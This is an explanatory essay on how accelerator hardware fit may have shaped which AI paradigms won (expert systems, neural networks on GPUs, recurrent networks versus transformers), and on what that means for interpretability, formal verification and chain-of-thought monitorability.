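# Whether hardware fit decides which AI paradigms win, and with them which safety properties

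## What hardware fit means and how it could decide safety

Hardware fit means how fully an AI method uses the arithmetic and memory speed of the chips available to it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) multiply large grids of numbers very fast but do most other things far more slowly. A method that spends nearly all its time multiplying grids gets most of an accelerator's speed, while one made of branching rules, or of long chains of steps that each depend on the previous one, may get a few per cent of it.

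Fit matters because computing costs money. Suppose two designs can reach the same performance and one costs ten times as much to train. Most developers will build the cheaper one, then hire for it, write software for it and order chips that suit it. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named the result in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020): an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. The idea can be as broad as a paradigm, a whole way of building AI, such as hand-written rules or the neural networks behind today's language models. (A neural network is a large web of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good.)

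Hooker wrote about lost scientific progress, but the same mechanism could also reduce safety. Designs differ in how well people can read them, prove things about them or monitor them for misbehaviour, and a buyer comparing training costs doesn't see those differences. The worry depends on both a hardware link and a safety link. The hardware link is that accelerators favour some designs strongly enough to change which one wins. The safety link is that the losing design had a safety property that the winner lacks and that would be hard to add. The hardware made no difference if the losing design would have lost on any chip, and little safety was lost if that design was readable only in small demonstrations. Chips could also favour a design that is easier to oversee than its rivals, in which case the worry would be a change of chips.

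### The safety properties at stake

A system is interpretable by design when its builders made it so that people can follow its internal workings. For example, a reader can trace any decision made by a short list of if-then rules for approving loans. An ordinary neural network is not interpretable by design. Researchers can sometimes analyse one successfully after training, but they need tools that somebody has to invent and that may miss things.

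A system is formally verifiable when a mathematical proof can show that it has a stated property for every input in a given set. For example, a proof might show that a controller never commands a speed above some limit for any sensor reading within a given range, whereas testing would check only some of those readings. The proof guarantees only what was formally stated, though, and nobody has a formal statement of "honest" or "harmless" to prove.

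Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour. For language models, the main method is to read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This works to the extent that the important reasoning appears in the text. If a model reasons in internal numbers instead, the overseer can read little of that reasoning, however fluent the output.

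A system can have one of these properties without having the others. A language model can have opaque weights but a revealing chain of thought. A small neural controller can have a computer-checked proof even though people can't interpret its weights. So the claim that "the safer design lost" is too vague to test unless we say which property the design had.

### Why accelerators are fast at one operation

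Accelerators are fastest at dense matrix multiplication, which means multiplying full grids of numbers without skipping any entries. Most of a neural network's work takes this form. One grid holds the inputs and another holds a layer's weights. Each entry of the result comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of one grid by the matching numbers in a column of the other, then adding the products. This suits chips because the entries of the result do not depend on each other, so thousands of circuits can work at once. Each number is also used in many multiplications, so the chip can fetch it once and reuse it.

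Reuse is the more important of the two, because fetching a number often takes longer than doing arithmetic on it. Nvidia's H100 GPU, introduced in 2022, has several layers of memory, and the small ones close to the arithmetic circuits are much faster than the large one outside the chip. The sizes and speeds below come from *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024). The last column is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by each speed.

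| Memory on the H100 | Size | Speed | Operations per byte needed to keep the arithmetic units busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip memory | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 295 |
| Shared on-chip cache | 50 MB | 12 TB/s | about 82 |
| Local memory in each of 132 processing blocks | 228 KB each | 31 TB/s in total | about 32 |

A program for matrix multiplication uses these layers by splitting the matrices into tiles. Each processing block loads one tile from each input matrix into its local memory, multiplies them, and keeps the partial sums in registers (the tiny stores nearest the circuits). It repeats this with the next pair of tiles until the result tile is finished, then writes that tile out once. Larger tiles let the block reuse each loaded value more often. In 16-bit arithmetic, a result tile of *m* by *n* entries gives *mn*/(*m* + *n*) operations per byte loaded, so a tile of 128 by 256 gives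 about 85, just above the minimum needed when loading from the shared cache. Neighbouring blocks use many of the same inputs and can load them from the cache, which further reduces traffic to off-chip memory.

The multiplication happens in tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small tiles and add up the results. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *peak flops* calculates the H100's headline speed. Each tensor core does 1,024 operations per clock tick, and the chip has 528 of them running at 1.83 billion ticks per second, which comes to about 989 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's advertised figure of 1,979 trillion assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the weights, which works only if the zeros follow a regular pattern (structured sparsity) rather than being scattered at random.

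Work that does not fit the tensor cores runs on much slower units. The same NVIDIA specification lists 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, roughly a fifteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate. Shah and colleagues put the rate for exponentials at 3.9 trillion per second. Even the transformer, the winning design behind nearly all large language models, has parts that fit the chip badly. One is the exponentials in attention, the step in which a transformer compares each piece of text with the others. Shah and colleagues calculate that in a typical configuration, attention needs 512 times as many multiplication operations as exponentials, but the exponentials run 256 times more slowly, so they take half as long as all the multiplications together. In 8-bit arithmetic, the tensor cores run twice as fast but the exponential unit does not speed up, so the two take equal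 time.

### The roofline model and a worked example

Engineers estimate fit with the roofline model, explained in *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A computation needs time for arithmetic (operations divided by the chip's peak rate) and time for moving data (bytes divided by memory bandwidth). The chip can usually do both at once, so the longer of the two determines how long the computation takes. Which one is longer depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations done per byte moved. On a graph of speed against intensity, speed climbs in a straight line while memory is the limit, then levels off at the chip's peak rate, forming the roof.

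For the H100, the bend comes at about 295 operations per byte (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). Below that, some of the tensor cores' capacity goes unused. The bend is near 240 for Google's TPU v5e, and it works out to about 570 for the later TPU v6e using the textbook's figures.

Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this threshold. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2*n*³ operations and moves 6*n*² bytes, so the intensity is *n*/3 operations per byte, or about 1,365 when *n* is 4,096. The dot product of two lists of 16-bit numbers, by contrast, has an intensity of only half an operation per byte, however long the lists are.

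Generating text for a single user involves too little arithmetic per byte to keep the chip busy. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token requires a pass through all the weights. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes one operation per byte, against the 295 the chip needs. For a model with 8 billion weights, reading 16 billion bytes at 3.35 trillion bytes per second takes about 4.8 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

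Providers avoid this by serving many users at once. *How To Scale Your Model* shows that, for the layers that dominate a transformer, intensity roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch, so processing about 300 tokens at a time will keep a GPU fully busy. Training is easier because the whole text already exists, so the model can process thousands of tokens together. A design that must finish one token before it starts the next cannot do that within a single text. The same reasoning applies to the links between chips, where data moves far more slowly. In the textbook's example of two TPUs sharing one matrix multiplication, the inner dimension of the matrices has to exceed about 8,755 before the speed is limited by the arithmetic rather than the link.

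### Splitting the cost of a design in two

A design can be expensive because it needs more arithmetic, or because the chip does its arithmetic slowly. Only the latter is a hardware effect. Since running time is the number of operations divided by the rate at which they run, the cost of a losing design relative to the winner, at equal performance on the same chip, separates cleanly:

relative cost = operations ratio × utilisation ratio

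The operations ratio is how many times more operations the losing paradigm needs to reach the same performance. The utilisation ratio is how many times more operations per second the winning paradigm achieves.

Two hypothetical designs show why the number of operations and the speed of running them should be considered separately. Both cost twelve times as much as the winner. The first needs three times as many operations and runs them at a quarter of the speed. On a chip that ran every design equally fast, it would still cost three times as much and would probably still lose. The second needs half as many operations but runs them at one twenty-fourth of the speed, so on the same chip it would cost half as much as the winner. Only the second clearly loses because of the hardware. The cause is less clear when a design needs slightly more operations than the winner, because some buyers might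 pay two or three times as much for a design that comes with a proof, but not twelve times as much.

A serious flaw in the formula is that it does not account for the years of engineering effort spent on the winner, which affect both ratios. Better training recipes reduce the number of operations the winner needs. Better kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip) make it run faster, so the utilisation ratio counts some software improvements as hardware fit. The effect is large. When Shah and colleagues began, the best open attention kernel, FlashAttention-2, used 35 per cent of the H100's peak. Their rewrite reached 75 per cent on the same chip.

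*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly that effort is spread. The team, at Nvidia, set an AI coding agent to improve kernels on the company's B200 chip. Experts had already spent months tuning attention by hand for that generation of chips. After seven days and more than 500 attempted directions, the agent beat the best open attention kernel, FlashAttention-4, by at most 10.5 per cent and Nvidia's own by at most 3.5 per cent. On Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for standard attention that needs less computation, it achieved a speedup of up to 4.1 times over the existing library. Anyone comparing the two operations beforehand would have attributed a gap of up to fourfold to the chip, when it came from unfinished software. These are best cases for single operations, and a whole model would gain less, but they suggest that published utilisation ratios overstate the hardware effect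 for designs that few people have worked on.

Cheap automated tuning might therefore reduce the disadvantage of neglected designs, at least on familiar chips. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on Arm processors, found that strong agents match or beat production kernels on established instruction sets but struggle with SME2, a newer extension that has to be programmed differently. The finding is based on 20 kernels, and the benchmark did not cover GPUs.

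Any pair of ratios also applies only to one chip, at one date, doing one job. The same design can fit a chip well in training but poorly when it serves a single user.

### Hooker's argument and the case of capsule networks

Hooker argues mainly from history that good ideas need several things to go right at once, including suitable hardware. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get precise enough components, and others had to rediscover its principles a century later. Her most prominent case is neural networks, which did not succeed until GPUs became available decades later. She also counts software, because Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages that AI students learned until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

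Hooker writes that for decades general-purpose processors improved so quickly that specialised chips rarely paid off. As that improvement slowed, companies turned to chips for particular tasks. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes commercial sense only if its use will last more than three years. Designers therefore aim at operations they are sure people will still want, and matrix multiplication is the safest choice. Ideas that need other operations fall further behind with each generation of chips. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, in a post for Computer Architecture Today, describe this as a loop: chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build still more specialised chips for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) points out that the loop also has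 the benefit of concentrating effort on approaches that work now, as it did when deep learning advanced on GPUs.

Hooker acknowledges that there are few data points for showing that a particular idea lost because it fit the hardware poorly, and that "it is hard to model the counterfactual". She claims to have evidence that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue, which is much weaker than evidence that a better idea lost.

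Her modern example, capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, fits the weaker claim well. The standard design, the convolutional network, slides small filters across a picture and is poor at handling rotated objects and the way parts make up wholes. A capsule network groups its internal numbers into small bundles, each describing a part of an object. It then uses "routing by agreement" to work out, over several rounds, which higher bundles' predictions each lower bundle matches, and passes information up to those bundles.

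Barham and Isard ran into the hardware problem while researching capsule networks, as they describe in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). The new operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on accelerators, because accelerator software consists of a few large kernels that experts have tuned by hand, and none of them matched the capsule operations. They tried having a compiler generate a new kernel for an ordinary convolution, which is much simpler, but after an hour of searching the result was still eight times slower than it should have been. Another compiler, Tensor Comprehensions, did find a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one, but the search took about 17 minutes, and a whole model may need many kernels. The approach that worked best for capsules was to assemble them from operations that the software already supported. That meant copying and rearranging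 about a hundred times more data than the task required, which is a serious drawback on a chip so often limited by memory.

Capsule networks had a poor utilisation ratio, but part of the problem was missing software and was certainly fixable. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project at Princeton, made training 2.2 times faster with automatically generated kernels. These results don't give the operations ratio, which depends on how much arithmetic capsules need to match a convolutional network on hard images. Without it, we can't tell whether a better-suited chip would have made capsules win or only made them run faster. Capsules were designed to improve vision, not safety, so they test only whether hardware fit decides which paradigms win.

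### Rival explanations

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, so AI methods that can use more of it eventually win. Luck plays little part in this account. Sutton finds the same pattern throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use far more computing power overtakes it. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

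If that is right, interpretability by design has a problem that new chips would not solve. A system is readable largely because its parts correspond to human concepts, and Sutton advises against building those concepts in because the world is too complex for them. The readable design would then do worse on the operations ratio, and the gap would widen with scale.

Using Sutton against Hooker has a weakness, however, because it treats computation as all one kind. After 2010, it was mainly dense matrix multiplication that became cheap, so a method that scaled well with the computing on sale was, to some extent, a method that fitted the chips. Sutton's own account of the chess match mentions special hardware. His lesson explains why search and learning beat hand-coded knowledge. It is much less useful for explaining why one learning method beats another, and most contests over AI designs since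 2012 have been between learning methods.

Another reply to Hooker is that brains and neural networks run on much the same principles. Both are large, flexible networks that learn mostly by predicting what comes next. On this view, they look different because their hardware differs. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and keeps its memory in the same place as its processing, which makes sparse connections and repeated loops through a small circuit efficient. A GPU has far more power available but must load every weight from memory, so it works best with dense grids and large batches. Successful methods therefore adapt shared principles to the hardware. The hardware isn't arbitrary either, because memory takes up chip area and moving data farther takes longer, so any fast digital processor will face some version of the same memory bottleneck.

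This is a good objection to the word "lottery", but it isn't reassuring about safety, because on this view hardware still shapes the form that intelligence takes, and the safety properties depend on that form. The form includes whether connections are sparse enough for a person to trace, and whether a model reasons in text or in internal loops. The claim that GPUs had to be the way they are also seems stronger for some features than for others. Physics makes distant memory slow, but chips devote nearly all their arithmetic to dense multiplication partly because of what customers wanted.

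### Evidence that would separate these views

The most useful measurement is the operations ratio at equal performance. If the losing design needed more arithmetic than the winner, Sutton's account is enough to explain the loss. If it needed less and still lost, there was another cause, and the utilisation ratio is the first thing to check. How the operations ratio changes with scale matters as much as its value at any one scale. Sutton's argument implies that a design full of human knowledge falls further behind as models grow, whereas a pure hardware handicap would leave the ratio roughly steady.

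The most direct test of hardware fit is to compare two designs on chips with different strengths. If their ranking reverses, the hardware affected it. One design's dominance across many brands of accelerator is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies built most of those chips with that design in mind. It would also help to give each design the same engineers, or a week each of an AI agent's time, because the remaining gap would then more closely reflect the hardware.

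These tests don't show whether hardware fit also decides safety properties. That requires a separate comparison, again at equal performance, because a small network that people can read may be readable because it is small. A fair comparison would scale the losing design until it performs as well as the winner, then compare it with the winner as examined with the best inspection tools available for it. Few researchers have run this experiment, partly because the losing design is seldom built large enough for the result to be meaningful.

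## Symbolic AI and neural networks, 1980 to 2012

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI. They wrote down what people know about a subject as facts and rules, and the computer reasoned by combining them. Only a minority worked on neural networks, then and for years afterwards. Hooker's main example of a hardware lottery is the long delay before neural networks succeeded, since researchers already had most of the necessary algorithms. The switch from rules to networks also seems to have made AI systems much harder to read.

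### How an expert system reasons

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to a case. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, is among the best documented. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which it uses three rules to identify an organism in a blood sample:

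- Rule 027 gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen).
- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (certainty 0.8).
- Rule 003: if the sample came from a sterile source, and the organism matches members of its family in how it responds to air, then each of those members is a candidate (certainty 0.9).

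MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it tries Rule 003, which depends on the organism's family. To find the family, it tries Rule 037, which depends on where the patient caught the infection. No rule can settle that, so the program prompts the doctor for the answer. MYCIN also multiplies certainties. If a premise about oxygen has a certainty of 0.8 and the rule that uses it has a certainty of 0.8, the conclusion about the family has a certainty of 0.64.

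When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. The program then prints Rule 037, separating the conditions it has already established from the one still open. Typing WHY again brings up Rule 003. If the doctor types HOW about the oxygen finding, the program names Rule 027, and for the gram stain it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. MYCIN can do this because it keeps a record of every goal and rule it tries, and because its rules are built from about 60 basic expressions, each with an English template. Since the explanation is a printout of the steps that produced the answer, it can't be a plausible story made up afterwards.

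Rules can also allow a kind of proof. ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment, had rules that used definite values instead of degrees of certainty. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* describes a checker that gathers all the rules for setting one value, such as a drug dose, and tabulates every combination of their conditions. In one example, three conditions with two values each gave eight combinations. The checker found a redundant pair of rules, a conflicting pair, and two combinations that no rule covered. This is formal verification of that set of rules, but only for completeness and consistency, so a rule base could pass and still recommend the wrong dose.

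### Machines built for symbolic AI

Symbolic AI had its own hardware long before neural networks had any that lasted. Most American AI programs were written in Lisp, a language for manipulating lists of symbols, in which the type of a value can change while the program runs. Ordinary computers needed extra instructions to check those types and reclaim unused memory. The Lisp machine was a workstation with circuits that helped with both tasks. In *Symbolics, Inc*, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues trace it to Thomas Knight, Jack Holloway and Richard Greenblatt at MIT in the late 1970s. Much of the attraction was having a computer to oneself, because when Symbolics started selling these machines, fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory were sharing one computer with a one-megahertz processor.

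The machines sold in small numbers, and Symbolics could not improve its processor as fast as the makers of mass-market chips improved theirs. In *The Lisp Machine*, Withington (1991), who worked at Symbolics, attributed the machine's poor reputation to the failure of many vendors, the shift to standardised systems and the progress of RISC processors (chips with simpler, faster instructions). He thought it was too early to write the machine off, but the market did not recover. The Lisp machine had failed as a product, but it is much less clear that symbolic AI had failed as a method, because the chips that beat the Lisp machine also ran Lisp, and anyone with a rule-based program could move it to a cheaper workstation.

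The Japanese government launched a more ambitious effort, the ten-year Fifth Generation project, in 1982. Its engineers built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors for logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and running it means searching for a proof. But programmers had to learn an unfamiliar parallel logic language, few people outside the project had a use for it, and ordinary processors had become much faster by the time the machines were ready. The project ended without commercial success.

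The Connection Machine of 1985, from the American company Thinking Machines, had up to 65,536 tiny processors that each handled one bit at a time. Its designer, Daniel Hillis, wanted to give each concept in a web of knowledge its own processor, so that the machine could search the whole web at once. Researchers ran a neural network on it in 1987, and a later version gained proper arithmetic units and sold to scientists for simulations. It therefore seems too simple to group it, as Hooker does, with the Fifth Generation machines as hardware that favoured Lisp and Prolog and suited neural networks badly. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out.

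Specialised chips for neural networks were failing for similar reasons. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". One of them had seen this happen with analogue chips, reprogrammable chips and parallel computers. GPUs avoided these problems because video game players paid for their development. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and faster cards that ran the same code came out regularly.

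### What GPUs did for neural networks

The first measured gains were small. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in three ways: with their own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor (the baseline), with Intel's tuned mathematics library on the same processor, and on an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra GPU. The last column below shows the GPU's speed divided by that of the tuned library.

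| Hidden units in the network | Tuned CPU library, against the baseline | GPU, against the baseline | GPU, against the tuned library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1× | 1.3× | 0.6× |
| 600 | 2.2× | 2.3× | 1.0× |
| 1,000 | 2.2× | 3.3× | 1.5× |

The reported speedup of more than threefold mostly reflected slow CPU code. A rival card from ATI trained up to seven times faster than the baseline, but its 24-bit arithmetic doubled the error rate. The GPU code was also held back, because neither manufacturer had published the details programmers needed to tune it for the card's memory.

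Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues faced the same problem with convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They rearranged each convolution into a matrix multiplication so that tuned libraries could run it. With a good CPU library, this gave a speed-up of 2.4 to 3.0 times, while the GPU version gave 3.1 to 4.1 times. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, the GPU version was about a third faster than the improved CPU version.

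By 2009 the reported gains were far larger. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford trained one type of deep network up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor, cutting the training time from several weeks to about a day. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a speed-up of about a hundredfold for convolutional networks. If tuning could have made their CPU code two or three times faster, as it could the Microsoft code, the GPU would still have been more than thirty times faster. Both GPUs and the tools for programming them had improved. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues had to write their arithmetic as instructions for colouring pixels in triangles. Scherer and Behnke could use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on GPUs.

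A year later Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland produced the clearest evidence that a lack of computing power had been holding neural networks back. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained a plain but much larger network with back-propagation, an algorithm they called "ancient", which adjusts each weight according to its share of the error. The network got 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits wrong (0.35 per cent). The best result by anyone else, 0.4 per cent, had stood for seven years, according to *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011). In the 2010 paper, Cireşan and colleagues reported that their GPU was more than 40 times as fast as "standard microprocessors", a vague baseline. Each network took over 10<sup>15</sup> weight updates at up to 5 billion per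 second, which works out to at least 2.3 days. At a fortieth of that speed, training would have taken at least three months.

The two most famous results of 2012 are less useful for measuring the advantage of GPUs over CPUs. AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, cut the error rate in the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest to about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two gaming GPUs, but there was no CPU run to compare it with. The other result was a Google network that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker contrasts it with work a year later by Adam Coates and colleagues, who, in Hooker's account, did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The Coates paper describes three machines with four GPUs each, so twelve GPUs is probably the fairer count. Either way, the baseline is weak, because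 Google had spread its cores over a thousand machines that had to keep exchanging data, and the number of cores is a poor guide to how fast a well-organised CPU system could have been.

### How much of the outcome hardware explains

Hardware explains much of the delay of neural networks, but the fit of the GPU is only part of that explanation. The 2010 paper estimates that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, a fortyfold gain, if that figure is right, would have taken five to eight years. At Hooker's rate for microprocessors alone, a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, it would have taken sixteen. So without GPUs neural networks would probably have arrived later, on ordinary processors, and much of the earlier delay lasted until computing of any kind got cheaper. Neural networks also needed more data. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million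 labelled photographs, a collection that did not exist in the 1990s.

Hardware is a much worse explanation for why symbolic AI lost. The Lisp machine business and enthusiasm for expert systems were both declining by the end of the 1980s, about fifteen years before anyone trained a useful neural network on a GPU. Hooker attributes some of symbolic AI's earlier popularity to how well it suited the languages and machines of the time. If so, symbolic AI, the readable paradigm, faded despite having the better hardware fit during its best years.

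GPUs did put other kinds of machine learning at a disadvantage. Before choosing neural networks, Steinkraus and colleagues considered support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, boosting and several kinds of search, and ruled them all out for a GPU because they need too much access to memory. Researchers rarely record choosing an algorithm so plainly on hardware grounds. One of the rejected methods, the decision tree, is readable when it is small. But trees still ran well on ordinary processors, so they survived without the speed-up.

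The decline of expert systems is easiest to understand through XCON, the best-known commercial one. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it, originally as R1, for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to check orders for its VAX computers and lay out the components. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes a first version with about 250 rules, which could handle simple orders after three months' work. Handling the special cases took another 500 rules. In a trial on 50 real orders, it made 12 mistakes. DEC put it into service in 1980 and expected it soon to get 90 per cent of orders right, but for the rest of that year factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of them. Some reports were false alarms or resulted from errors in the input data. Many others came from situations that no expert had thought to mention, which is what critics mean when they call such systems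 brittle.

Speed was also a problem, but rewriting the software solved it. By late 1980 an average order took 15 minutes on a VAX, and DEC wanted less than two. Charles Forgy rewrote the rule interpreter in a lower-level language than Lisp. In timing studies, an average order then took about 1.5 minutes on the same machine, a tenfold improvement.

The rules needed constant maintenance. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, DEC's engineers took about a year, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain XCON. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON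 was still worth the expense. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, puts its accuracy at 95 to 98 per cent and the saving to DEC at $25 million a year. But a company could afford that much labour only for a valuable and narrow task. Labelling photographs also takes labour, but almost anyone can do it, and a label doesn't have to be consistent with 6,000 others.

Hardware arguably deserves more of the blame. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, distinguished "high-road" systems, which reason from explicit first principles, from "middle-road" ones, which mostly use ready-made tactics supplied by experts. High-road systems were usually too slow for real problems on the computers and compilers of the day. Perhaps a program that could reason about why a circuit board needs a certain slot could have dealt with next year's board without a new rule. On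 this view, slow machines pushed companies into using shallow rules, and those rules made the systems brittle. Lisp machines were better workstations but not accelerators in the modern sense, and symbolic AI never got a cheap, mass-produced chip that ran it forty times faster.

Against this argument, ordinary processors became a thousand times faster over the next few decades and symbolic programs could use all of that speed, yet no comparable revival followed. XCON's task suggests why. McDermott estimated that configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each. If a program explores every path, each further step triples the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only about six steps further in the same time. Better search algorithms can improve on that, but XCON succeeded because it had enough knowledge at each step to avoid searching at all. The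 main difficulty was getting that knowledge from experts, which a faster chip would not have made easier.

An operations ratio is also hard to calculate for this contest, because the two sides were mostly good at different things. Nobody built a rule base that recognised photographs as well as AlexNet, however much computing it used, and the neural networks of the 1980s could not have configured a VAX computer.

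### Readability at thousands of rules

MYCIN's explanations had gaps even at modest size. William Clancey recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that he discovered this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule rules out the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN does not contain that reason, so no number of WHY queries will produce it. Doctors often could not justify their rules either, or did so slowly and tentatively.

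Other omissions matter more to an overseer. The order of the conditions in a rule determined which possibility MYCIN pursued first, but the rule's writers did not record their reasons for that order. The order of the rules also mattered, and it was just the order in which somebody had typed them in. Some rules existed mainly to control when others would run, although they looked the same as the rest. A reader could therefore understand each rule and still miss the strategy, which was implicit in how the rules and their conditions were arranged. The certainties were ambiguous too. According to Clancey, they mixed the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a reader who took 0.8 for a probability would miss a value judgement.

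McDermott observed that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. His team rewrote R1 in 1980, cutting it from 750 rules to about 500 while adding features, and he expected it to need rewriting again. By 1987 XCON was performing well but, according to Soloway and colleagues, becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC was developing a new rule language for its successor. The knowledge had also become too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules and let people specialise.

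Automatic checking also has limits. A table of every combination doubles in length with each added two-valued condition, so the eight rows of the ONCOCIN example would become about a million with twenty conditions. Many of the rows are meaningless (Suwa and colleagues mention pregnant men), and an expert has to identify them. The method also relied on ONCOCIN's values being definite. In a system that uses degrees of certainty, like MYCIN, several combinations can partly hold at once, and rules may overlap deliberately. Programs such as the one in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, written for an expert-system tool at Lockheed, could search a rule base for conflicts, redundant rules and circular chains, but not for rules that were simply wrong.

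Still, engineers could trace a large rule base's mistakes to their source, a valuable property that AlexNet never had. When XCON got an order wrong, they could correct the rule or component description responsible, and all 12 mistakes in the 1979 trial were easy to fix. Some later systems also recovered part of what XCON had lost. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a program at AT&T that configured telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's computers. The program used a deliberately limited language, with no way to express "not" and no full "or", so that the computer could detect contradictions efficiently. With a little help, product experts could read what was written in it and point out mistakes. This worked because engineers had already defined every part and constraint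 on paper. No such documents exist for what a cat looks like, so AlexNet never had a readable competitor that could have lost because of hardware.

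## Recurrent networks and transformers

Until 2017, the best systems for translating and modelling language were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers replaced them within a few years. Both designs learn from data rather than relying on hand-written knowledge, and both run on GPUs, so hardware fit has a better chance of explaining the outcome than it did with expert systems.

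### Training one token at a time or all at once

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each token, the network computes a new state from the old one:

*h*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the current token, written as a list of numbers. The function *f* multiplies both inputs by learned weights and passes the result through a curve that squashes large values. The network predicts the next token from *h*<sub>t</sub>. To compute the state at token 500 it needs the state at token 499, which needs the state at token 498, and so on back to the start. The states must therefore be computed one at a time, even in training, when the whole text is available in advance. Training then follows the same chain backwards to work out how much each weight contributed to the errors. The most successful recurrent design, the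 LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, adds gates that control how much of the memory to keep, but it still has to compute its states in order.

Unlike a recurrent layer, a transformer layer can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, because no position depends on another position's result from the same layer. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A small network then processes each position separately. One matrix multiplication can produce the queries for the whole text, and another can compare them with all the keys. A mask blanks out the scores for later tokens, so the model can't use the token it is predicting. In one pass, the model predicts every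 next token in the text, each from the actual tokens before it.

If one layer's update counts as one step, a six-layer recurrent network processes a text of 1,000 tokens in 1,005 steps. Its layers work in parallel, since each can start on a token as soon as the layer below has finished with it. A six-layer transformer takes six steps, each of them much larger. The backward pass roughly doubles both numbers. For a text ten times as long, the recurrent network would take 10,005 steps and the transformer would still take six.

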